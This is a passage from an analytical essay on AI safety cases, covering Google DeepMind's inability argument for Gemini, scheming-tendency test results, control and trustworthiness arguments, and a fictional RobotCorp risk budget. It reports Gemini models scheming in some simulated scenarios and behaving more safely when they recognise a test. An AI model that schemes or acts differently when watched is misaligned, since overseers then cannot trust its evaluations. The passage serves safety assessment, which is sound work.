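Even so, Google DeepMind made a stronger case for safety than it could have by counting failures. The 16 challenges involved about 800 attempts. A record of 800 ordinary tasks without a disaster would exclude only disaster rates above about one in 270, a bound too weak to be useful for severe harm. The company instead tested for abilities that it thought a disaster would require, which gave a reason to expect no disaster without waiting to see whether one happened. The tests also gave outsiders specific premises to challenge. But they did not produce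 a failure rate, or any way to calculate one from the scores.

### How long the claim could last

Google DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. A three-month review would use up most of that time. The argument also relied on the model lacking certain abilities, and the company was working to improve some of them, since a useful assistant has to understand its situation, plan ahead and anticipate what people are thinking.

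The forecast held up on Google's own tests. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, hardly any change. But *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and that Gemini 3 models showed notably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5. These tests measured what the models tended to do, not the most they could do. The rates could be too low, because the models sometimes recognised a scenario as a test and usually behaved more safely when they did.

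Google has since planned for what to do if the inability argument fails. The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Once a model reaches that level, the company can still accept the risk if precautions have made the risk low enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous. The first would be a control argument and the second a trustworthiness argument. This answers the complaint that the company had no criteria for accepting the risk, although Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. This version of the framework came out ten days before the date on the review, so it isn't a response to the review's published version.

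### A target of 1 in 10,000

A company that buys an AI model might hope to reuse the developer's safety case, as a carmaker uses a supplier's documents for a part. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) tries this with Google DeepMind's case. The example is a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people and whose chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software.

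The case didn't transfer to RobotCorp because Google DeepMind had made its claim for use inside Google, and a customer gets the model without Google's overseers. RobotCorp also wanted to avoid losses of $10 million, while the earlier reviewers had assumed a threshold of $1 billion, and the known defeaters were still unresolved. The team kept the inability argument as one of three supports, alongside physical limits on the robots and checks on the agent's code, but expected to drop it from any later version. Barrett and colleagues also doubt that inability arguments will last for the most capable models, and cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

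RobotCorp's top-level claim was that the agent, including any updates over the next three months, had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm. The team defined unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty over the lifetime of the products the agent helped to make. The claim applied to a particular model version, its supporting software and its permissions. If any of these changed, the agent could suggest code but not add it to the product until it had passed its checks again. This is a better safeguard than an expiry date alone, though one team member noted that the agent might become more capable just by becoming familiar with the company's code.

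The team allowed a risk of 1 in 20,000 for harm involving human malice, 1 in 40,000 for the agent's mistakes and 1 in 40,000 for its scheming. These limits add up to the overall target of 1 in 10,000, but the team had no data showing that any of them was achievable. It recorded in its list of defeaters that the overall target had "no derivation" and no assessment of confidence. The team member who examined how well a decision-maker would understand the decision rated the decision-maker's grasp of where the figure came from as "not at all", and noted that the decision depended on the figure.

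RobotCorp could not have obtained the missing support from operation alone. By the rule of three, it would need 30,000 three-month periods, or 7,500 years, without unacceptable harm, and would then have to wait for the products' lifetimes to end. Most of the other evidence the team wanted, such as how many planted faults the code checks would catch, was still "to be gathered".

The team therefore changed the decision facing RobotCorp's head of product development. For now, it was only whether to pay for building the controls and collecting the evidence, before any decision to deploy the agent.
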